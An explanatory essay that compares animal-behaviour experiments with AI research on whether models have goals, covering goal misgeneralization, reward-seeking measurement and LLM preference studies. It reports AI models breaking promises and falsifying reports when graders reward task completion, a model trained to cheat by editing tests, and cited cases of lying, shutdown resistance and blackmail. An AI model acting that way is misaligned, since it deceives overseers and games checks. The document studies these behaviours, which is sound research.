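When the cheese is on the left, a mouse that wants it can look the same as a mouse with a habit of turning left. Moving the cheese can tell them apart. Psychologists who study animals face this problem constantly, because evolution has fitted most animals' behaviour to the places where they live. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) point out in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that even behaviour not caused by beliefs or desires will look rational in natural surroundings. They argue that researchers who want to find out what produces the behaviour have to observe the animal where its actions no longer have their usual consequences.

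An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a system's surroundings, its beliefs, how much an outcome is worth to it, or its internal workings. An intervention is useful when the system would respond differently depending on which of two rival goals it had.

### Rats and spoiled food

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press in order to get the food. Alternatively, past rewards may have left it with a habit of pressing whenever it is in the box. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished these explanations by putting rats off the food:

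1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type, whether or not they pressed.
2. One group then acquired an aversion to the food they had pressed for. A control group acquired an aversion to the other food.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The rats that had gone off the food they used to press for pressed less than the control group, which had gone off a different food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the experimenters created both aversions with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Both groups had the injections, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. A further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

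The test depends on the third step, in which the lever delivers no food. If the lever still delivered food, each press would lead to a nasty taste, which could weaken a mere habit too. Without any food, a rat will press less only if it combines two things it learned separately: that the lever brings this food, and that this food is now disgusting. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that psychologists treat it as a sign of habit when the rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse if offered.

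Experimenters can also make a food temporarily less attractive by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one flavour of liquid food for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after drinking the flavour it had delivered than after drinking a different one. Each mouse took the test under both conditions, so the experimenters could compare it with itself.

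An action can start as a way of getting food and become a habit. According to Bouton, this can happen after about 360 rewarded presses when a rat is free to press a lever throughout a long session. But when presses earned food only during a 30-second tone, rats were still pressing for the food after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Bouton and his colleagues then varied how reliably the tone led to food. Rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn it during only half of the tones did not. Habits also weaken when the rat moves to a different box. Whether a rat is pressing the lever for food can therefore depend on how long it has trained and which box it is in, even if the pressing looks the same.

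### When nothing changes

A rat that keeps pressing isn't necessarily acting out of habit, because the experimenter may have failed to change what the rat wanted. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that work for sugar water. Making them thirsty instead of hungry should change how much they want it, but it affects their behaviour only if they have previously consumed sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Balleine and colleagues found in several experiments that rats pressed less only after tasting the spoiled food again, although another laboratory saw the reduction without this step. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if a test does too little to reduce an outcome's value.

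A change in behaviour is better evidence for a goal than a lack of change is against one. Results from one kind of system also may not carry over to another. Overtraining readily produces habits in rats, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to induce them experimentally in people.

Heyes and Dickinson require a second kind of evidence. An animal acts for a goal only if it also acts on a belief that the action will achieve the goal, so experimenters should change what the action does. In one of their examples, a pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. The pigeon eventually stopped pecking, but when food followed the signal again, it went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in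 40 trials.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still reasonably believe that approaching the food works, since it does get food some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon resumes pecking because it has been getting food without pecking. If it pecked in order to eat, getting food when it held back would have taught it to keep holding back. So the pigeon isn't pecking to get food, though it may well want food.

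### Moving the coin

The best-known experiment of this sort on an AI system used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to get there reliably, so its goal seemed to be reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still got over the obstacles, so it had not simply lost its ability to play the game.

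This is strong evidence that the coin wasn't the agent's goal, but it doesn't establish what the goal was. "It wants to reach the end of the level" and "it runs to the right" both fit the behaviour. To distinguish between them, an experimenter could put the end of the level on the left, or build a wall that the agent can pass only by going back.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of test into a definition, in which an agent is roughly a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. The pecking pigeon fails this test, and so does a thermostat. If someone replaces the boiler with an air conditioner, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But an engineer who knew about the air conditioner would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and the engineer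 together would pass.

For a trained network, the verdict similarly depends on whether we count its training as part of the system. More training with the coin in different places would probably have given the CoinRun agent a different policy, but the finished network did not adapt. A language model may adapt without further training if someone tells it that the effects of two commands have been swapped. An experimenter can easily check this by making the swap and seeing whether the model still reaches the same outcome.

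### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to tell whether a coding agent wants correct code or its reviewer's approval. Developers face the same problem on a large scale, because an automatic grader scores a model's answers during training. The model may have learned to do what its developers intended, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found a way to tell which it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the details.

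*Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The obvious test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise the test. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. About 4,600 documents described each party's preferences. They said nothing about how AI models behave, so the model could not simply copy behaviour from them. Two copies of the model learned opposite things, for example about two ways of building a list in the programming language Python:

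| | First copy learns | Second copy learns |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader rewards | List comprehensions | For-loops |
| What users prefer | For-loops | List comprehensions |

The measure is the percentage of the first copy's answers that use list comprehensions, minus the percentage for the second copy. A model that always follows the grader gets 100 − 0 = 100, one that always follows users gets 0 − 100 = −100, and one that writes lists out of habit gets 0.

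Each copy has to learn about both parties because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned only that European law favoured list comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must endorse the law and used list comprehensions.

They also checked the method on models whose goals they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader scored 81 when the documents set the grader against users. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this version had not learned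 its goal very well. That may be right, but a method biased towards the grader would give the same result.

Such a bias matters less when comparing models, because it should affect all of them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, its average score in favour of the grader was 86, compared with 33 for the original model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 scored 15, compared with 2 for its original.

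The main experiment compared four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The later copies sided with the grader more, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and European law, the scores changed much less. This suggests that the later copies hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general.

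Højmark and colleagues then used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it could not finish its task without it. One version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

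| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early copy and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. The result was similar in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to regulators.

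The late copy broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. One explanation is that the late copy already assumed that the grader rewarded only finishing the task.

This is good evidence that the late copy's honesty in these tests depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. It doesn't show whether the copy wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. Their evidence about the effect of training comes from one run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. As with the rats, a score of 0 would be hard to interpret, because the model may not care about the grader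 or may not have recalled what the documents said.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues changed the model's situation and also looked inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, 300 mazes drawn in text, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and asked it to take the shortest route to a goal square. It could see the whole maze at every step. They reflected each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. A model with a habit of moving up or to the right should do worse in some of these versions, but neither the share of runs that reached the goal nor the share of correct moves changed significantly. The smallest p-value was 0.18, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18 per cent of the time.

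These changes help rule out simple habits, but they don't test one goal against another as the useless key does. The model picked up that key in 17 per cent of runs. When a locked door made the key necessary, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of these runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

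Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door. Changing the prompt would help separate these explanations.

They also trained a *probe* to test whether the model's mistakes came from representing the maze incorrectly. A probe is a small network trained to extract information from a larger network's *activations*, the numbers that the larger network computes as it processes an input. This one predicted what was in each square of the maze and was right about 70 per cent of the time. On average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was less accurate for walls.

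Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistaken moves against the decoded map. They counted a mistake as explained if the move would have been correct in a maze that matched the map. The results depended on how many walls the maze had.

| Density of walls | Moves correct in the real maze | Mistaken moves correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
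| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 37.4% |

Dennett held that attributing a false belief requires a special explanation. A map decoded from the activations could provide one, because it gives evidence of the false belief that does not depend on the mistaken move.

However, the evidence in this study is weaker than the percentages make it appear. On average, 87 per cent of the model's moves were correct in the real maze, but only 83 per cent were correct on the decoded map, so some of the map's errors probably come from the probe rather than the model. An open maze also often has two equally good moves out of four, so some moves that are wrong in the real maze would be correct on an imprecise map by chance. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal. They interpret this as a sign that the model plans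 under uncertainty, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

The activations also contained some information about the model's plans. A second probe predicted the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66 per cent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

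A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probes had found, Arghal and colleagues tried *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. They took pairs of mazes that differed in where the model or the goal was and had no best move in common. If the model uses the activations that represent the goal's position, copying them from one maze to the other should make it choose a move that suits the first maze.

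A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Copying the activations from a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts across three layers. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but replacing every layer's activations for the text that describes the maze is more or less the same as giving the model the other maze. The probes had read the map from individual layers, so the single-layer failures leave open whether the model was using that map at all. The information it acted on may have been spread across many layers.

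### Can looking inside replace watching?

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot settle what goal a system has, partly because a system with a bad goal might behave well whenever that served its purpose. They cite Chalmers, who wants researchers to explain AI systems by finding their attitudes towards propositions, which he calls *propositional interpretability*. According to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, he thinks researchers need to know whether a system believes that a war is happening or is trying to start one, not just that it has activated the concept of war.

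Chalmers's ideal is a *thought log*, which would record a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but he thinks a partial one could be useful. Existing methods are far from producing even a partial log. Probes, for example, mostly find states that resemble beliefs, but attributing a goal requires finding a state that resembles a desire.

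The philosophers Friedman and Duede reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that methods for looking inside a model can't identify beliefs and desires without careful study of what the model does. One of their reasons is that a probe's results depend on the categories researchers choose. In earlier work on the board game Othello, probes that looked for black and white squares gave very different results from probes that distinguished the two players' turns. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect what a model takes to be true might instead detect what experts widely believe.

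Their main objection is that a probe could easily confuse belief with mere acceptance, because both affect what a speaker says and both have to fit with the other things she says. A lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. To tell the two states apart, someone has to change the evidence or the stakes. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is practically at stake.

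Friedman and Duede suspect that the same is true of desires. Someone who desires an outcome typically does what they think will bring it about, pays attention to information about it, and is pleased when it seems to have happened. Researchers may need to give a language model choices in many different environments to find out whether it meets enough conditions like these. If so, perfect access to its internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient. Friedman and Duede still want to use such access, combined with demanding tests of behaviour in different settings.

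They seem right that interpreting internal evidence requires looking at behaviour. Activations aren't labelled, and a pattern counts as a goal rather than a belief because of what it leads the system to do. Chalmers need not disagree, since one of the principles he uses for interpreting internal states is that their content depends partly on how the system uses them. Dennett made a similar point about shopping lists in the head. Rajcic and Søgaard failed to read a network's task from its raw weights, which may also show how little we can learn from internal evidence alone, though activations are easier to connect with behaviour than weights are.

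In principle, only internal evidence can expose a system like Block's lookup-table machine, which passes every test of its conversation. Internal evidence is also useful when a model might recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues report that the AI developer Anthropic monitored the activations of its model Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5 per cent of the episodes it sampled, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention one and the model never wrote about it.

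An agent that wants to write correct code may also represent what its reviewer likes, just as a careful employee may know her manager's tastes without working to please him. To find out whether that representation guides the agent, a researcher has to change it and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with a later model, Claude Fable 5. Pushing the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. The reward may have fallen because the model had been trying to please its grader, or because the intervention damaged its ability to do the tasks. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by also scoring whether the model did what the user asked, in tasks where the grader rewards something different.

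## A worked case: do language models want what they say they prefer?

Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a language model to choose between two outcomes, and it nearly always picks the same one. It seems natural to say the model wants that outcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew a conclusion of this kind from the choices of 23 models among 500 outcomes, and other researchers have since tested that conclusion.

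In each question, Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked the model which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders because order can affect the answer. A model that always answers "A" therefore picks each outcome half the time and looks indifferent between them.

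### From choices to a utility function

To summarise the choices, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The language model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw, so the probability that it chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

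Suppose a model chooses a library over a playground for a town 84 per cent of the time, and a playground over a car park 69 per cent of the time. For simplicity, let every outcome have a variance of 0.5, so that the square root in the formula equals 1. Since Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69, means of 1.5 for the library, 0.5 for the playground and 0 for the car park fit these choices. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the library over the car park Φ(1.5) = 93 per cent of the time.

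This kind of utility function can fail to fit, unlike R_π, which fits any behaviour. If the model chose the car park over the library 70 per cent of the time, its preferences would be circular, and no means or variances could reproduce them. The function is also far shorter than what it describes, since it uses only 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, to cover 124,750 pairs. A good fit is therefore a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

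As models got larger, the fit improved and cycles became rarer. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight ways to answer the three questions are cycles. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. These models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

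Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it outright. The rule that describes its choices then differs from the rule it gives, as Wittgenstein said could happen.

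Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense and increasingly use them to guide decisions. The evidence that models choose consistently is much stronger than the evidence that values guide their decisions. When a model is asked which of two outcomes it prefers, answering "A" does nothing to bring A about. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a model that only answers such questions would score 0 for the goal of bringing A about, however consistent its answers were. Before calling A the model's goal, we would want to know whether the model's ranking of outcomes extends to new ones and whether it affects what the model does.

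### Seven versions of one outcome

Someone who would rather have a generator than a bicycle should normally still choose the generator if the generator is improved. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on this principle using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a *ladder* of seven versions, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 ladders whose order a second model, GPT-5.5, had confirmed.

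They then compared every version with the same 30 statements, asking each question 20 times, half in each order. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the test of *strict monotonicity* if the win rate never falls as the versions get better. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate this with two invented curves:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
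|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails only because version 5 wins slightly less often than version 4. The next table gives results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The last two columns show how many curves had a statistically reliable trend across the seven versions.

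| Model | Strictly monotone, no reasoning | Strictly monotone, reasoning | Reliable trend, no reasoning | Reliable trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised the share of monotone curves at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning had a higher share than the largest without it. The middle model had the highest share in both conditions, so coherence did not simply grow with scale. This is weak evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale, because it comes from one family of models and developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

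Strict monotonicity is a demanding test because one different answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. Suppose a model's true win rate rises evenly from 20 to 80 per cent across the seven versions. If its answers were independent draws, the measured rate would drop from one version to the next about one time in five, and most of its curves would fail. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' randomness as low as possible, so this kind of chance variation probably explains only some of the failures.

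The test also passes curves that never rise. A model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass, and it might be right to reject them if the comparison statement described something much better. But its answers would give no evidence that it preferred any version to another. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of monotone curves, 80.1 per cent, but the lowest share with a reliable trend, 58 per cent. Reasoning also made reliable trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from flatter curves.

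Less strict measures give a more favourable picture. When Ajayi and colleagues fitted each curve with the closest curve that never falls, the average R² was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also used each version's place on its ladder to predict choices they had held back. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's version and one in which it did not, the predictions ranked the first higher about 92 per cent of the time. Shuffling the places lowered this to 66 per cent.

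The failures are still hard to dismiss as disagreements about which version is better. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two versions from the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99 per cent of the time. Yet when it compared each version with the same third outcome, it sometimes chose the better one less often than the worse one. A Thurstonian model allows this if the better version has a higher variance as well as a higher mean. But when one version almost always wins the direct comparison, the difference in variance could explain only very small dips.

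So the models' preferences extend only roughly to new versions of an outcome. We can predict that a model will usually favour a much better version, but we can't treat its fitted utility as a fixed quantity that determines its choice in every comparison.

### Offering a model what it prefers

A coherent ranking might still have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering preferred outcomes as prizes. They first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, make choices about religions, countries, animal species and policies, and used these choices to fit utilities for the models. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, the rankings were mostly sensible, with elephants above cockroaches, but they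 also put atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that its work was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome each was written for. A model that wanted the higher-ranked outcome more should have tried harder to win it, just as a rat should press a lever less for a food it no longer likes.

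Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice. The table leaves out ties.

| First version | Second version | First version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as prize | Less preferred outcome as prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
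| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause as prize | No prize named | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred prize made no clear difference for any model on any task. The exhortation clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, whereas the preferred prize added fewer than two.

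On the scale used for the mouse and the cheese, a ranking that predicts 94.4 per cent of choices between two options scores about 0.48, close to the 0.49 of a mouse that goes to the cheese 95 per cent of the time. If we treat the writing contests as choices of the same kind, a win rate of 51.2 per cent scores about 0.0003. The ranking therefore predicts a model's survey choices very well but is almost no use for predicting how well it will write.

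The differences in utility do not seem to have been too small to matter, since larger differences did not lead to higher win rates, and even a prize of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better writing than no stated prize. The models were not already doing their best, since the exhortation improved their work. Letting them reason before writing essays did not help.

The models may have wanted the outcomes but not believed in the sponsor, and this is harder to rule out. A person who thought a prize was imaginary would not work harder for it. The models wrote worse when the prize would go to a harmful cause, so they don't simply ignore what a prize would pay for. But training that discourages helping with harm could have this effect whether or not a model expects anyone to spend the money. To check whether disbelief explains the results, an experimenter could first train the models on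 documents that describe the sponsor and its past payments, the method that Højmark and colleagues used for beliefs about graders.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the interval includes effects of a few percentage points and they did not test the most capable models available at the time. But anyone who claims these models want their top-ranked outcomes has to explain why the models did nothing noticeable to get them. The hypothesis that the models want to do what the prompt asks predicts the results better, since they performed better when the prompt asked for more effort.

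### Advice, refusals and games

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that preferences affected some other kinds of behaviour. They asked five unnamed leading models to choose between 72 entities that someone might donate to. They also asked the models to rank 36 of these directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

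In separate conversations, the models advised a simulated user who was deciding where to donate. Their recommendations closely followed their own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, or 0.80 to 0.91 when the user had $100,000 to divide. In a revised version of the study, Slama and colleagues gave the simulated users priorities that either matched or conflicted with the models' preferences, and again found that all five models' advice followed the models' own preferences.

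This is better evidence than the survey alone, because the model's choice could affect where money goes. But "which should I donate to?" is close to "which do you prefer?", so the agreement may show only that a model answers similar questions similarly. The prompt for the pairwise choices also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

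The refusals are more interesting because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A model may refuse because it wants to avoid helping entities it dislikes. Or developers may have trained it to be careful with controversial topics, which would make it rank controversial entities low and refuse more questions about them. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by comparing refusal rates for equally controversial entities that the model ranks differently.

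Preferences had much less effect on how well the models did a task. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and said that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no reliable difference. One of the models that did better answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks that required tools, no model showed a reliable effect, although the experiment was too small to detect a weak one.

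Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs something done. If so, preferences could affect behaviour more in a model with less of this training. The researchers think their results more likely reflect associations learned from text than the pursuit of a goal. Repeating the experiment on models with different amounts of helpfulness training would help decide between these explanations.

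*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict the models' moves in the final round of several games in which choices determine who gets what. No decisions remain after the final round, so the prediction doesn't depend on how far ahead a model plans or how it discounts later rewards, which avoids one of the errors Skalse and Abate warned about. The predicted and actual results differed most consistently in how much money the model itself received. The size of the difference in the other player's payoff and in environmental outcomes depended on the game and the model.

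An observer could also skip the survey and infer preferences from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide. They then work out which penalties for different outcomes would best explain its decisions, given those probabilities. These decisions are closer than survey answers to the ones we want to predict, but we still need to test whether the inferred preferences carry over to a different kind of task.

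### How much depends on the question

The order of the options can produce an apparent preference. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of a prompt can make a model's preferences appear or disappear, including a preference for whichever option comes first. Models seemed to favour the first option more when prompts were phrased as commands, and a prompt that had this effect when the options were names was likely to have it for cities too. An experimenter who used one wording throughout could easily mistake this effect for evidence of what the model likes.

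*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies similar checks to 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term rewards. It swaps the order of the options, changes their labels from a and b to x and y, and describes the decision in eight ways. Changing the description moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others. According to the paper, a model whose choice flips when only the labels change is responding to the surface of the question, not expressing a preference. This seems right for labels, but a new description may give the model a relevant reason to choose differently. For example, someone can sensibly be more patient with a household's money than with their own.

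*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct stated which of two countries it preferred in five contexts, including a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. With 15 countries, six traits and 20 repeats of each comparison, the experiment produced 63,000 choices for each wording of the instructions. Changing the context shifted the preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions did. So the preferences aren't just an accident of phrasing, but they may be specific to a context, such as writing a Reddit post, rather than general to the model.

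The preferences a model shows may also depend on the length of its answer, which matters because people mostly use chatbots for more than a single letter. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave small models everyday moral dilemmas and inferred their values from short and long answers. For the short answers, the models chose an action. For the long ones, they were asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with those for their most important values first. The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated. Preferences also changed with the number of arguments, though the lists of 10 and 20 agreed better with each other than with the list of 5. These models had about 7 to 9 billion weights and are now old, so larger, newer models may be more consistent. Some of the disagreement may also arise because choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks.

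Forced choices also hide indifference, because a model has to pick an option even if neither matters to it. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* describes a test in which models choose between tasks or opt out, with the value of opting out set to zero. Adding such an option would show whether a model that ranks A above B favours A or just minds it less than B.

### Apes, actors and anecdotes

Researchers have made a similar mistake with animals. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes and became convinced that the apes were producing sentences. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts how the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs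 asking over and over for an orange, and he may have learned only that signing a lot brings food sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues think some research on AI *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers don't share, repeats these errors. It relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and leaves unclear what would count as scheming. For example, many people have cited GPT-4's attempt to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) and lie to him, but fewer mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

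They also describe experiments that give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its work and to shut itself down. A good control would be to give the model conflicting advice about two desserts. If it wavered between them, it would be behaving in the same way as a model that sometimes keeps working when told to shut down, but the wavering wouldn't alarm anyone or sound like a wish to survive.

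Their objection to anecdotes does not apply directly to preference surveys, which use thousands of choices and report how well the fitted ranking predicts new ones, but the surveys still need controls. Without the exhortation as a control, Zhou and Ackerman could not have told whether the prizes had failed to motivate the models or the judges had missed improvements in the writing.

One reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that a single well-documented case can be enough to show that a behaviour is possible. If a developer says that its model never blackmails anyone, one genuine example refutes this. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal possible dangers, but answer that we can't tell from one example whether a behaviour will recur. When a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, we need to see more of her calls before deciding whether she is cheating or made a mistake.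 Both points seem correct, but attributing a goal requires evidence that the behaviour recurs, because a goal is supposed to help us predict further cases.

There is more disagreement about words such as "wants". Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of how he will behave at home. One can reply that the character may still have stable desires within the play, and that chatbot users mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant. If attributing desires to that character predicts what it does, the attribution is useful even if the underlying model has no such desires. This is a good reply, but it depends on the attribution predicting behaviour. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models were presumably playing the assistant, or a writer much like it, and the preferences did not predict how well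 they wrote.

### What survives

For models like these, the evidence supports attributing a ranking of outcomes to them. When such a model has to choose between two outcomes in this format and context, its choices mostly fit one order. That order also predicts choices the researchers didn't use to work it out, and it extends roughly to better and worse versions of the same outcomes.

The evidence also supports a somewhat broader disposition to favour high-ranked outcomes when the models give advice about them. It is less clear that refusals express the same preference, and the disposition has little visible effect on how well the models do other work.

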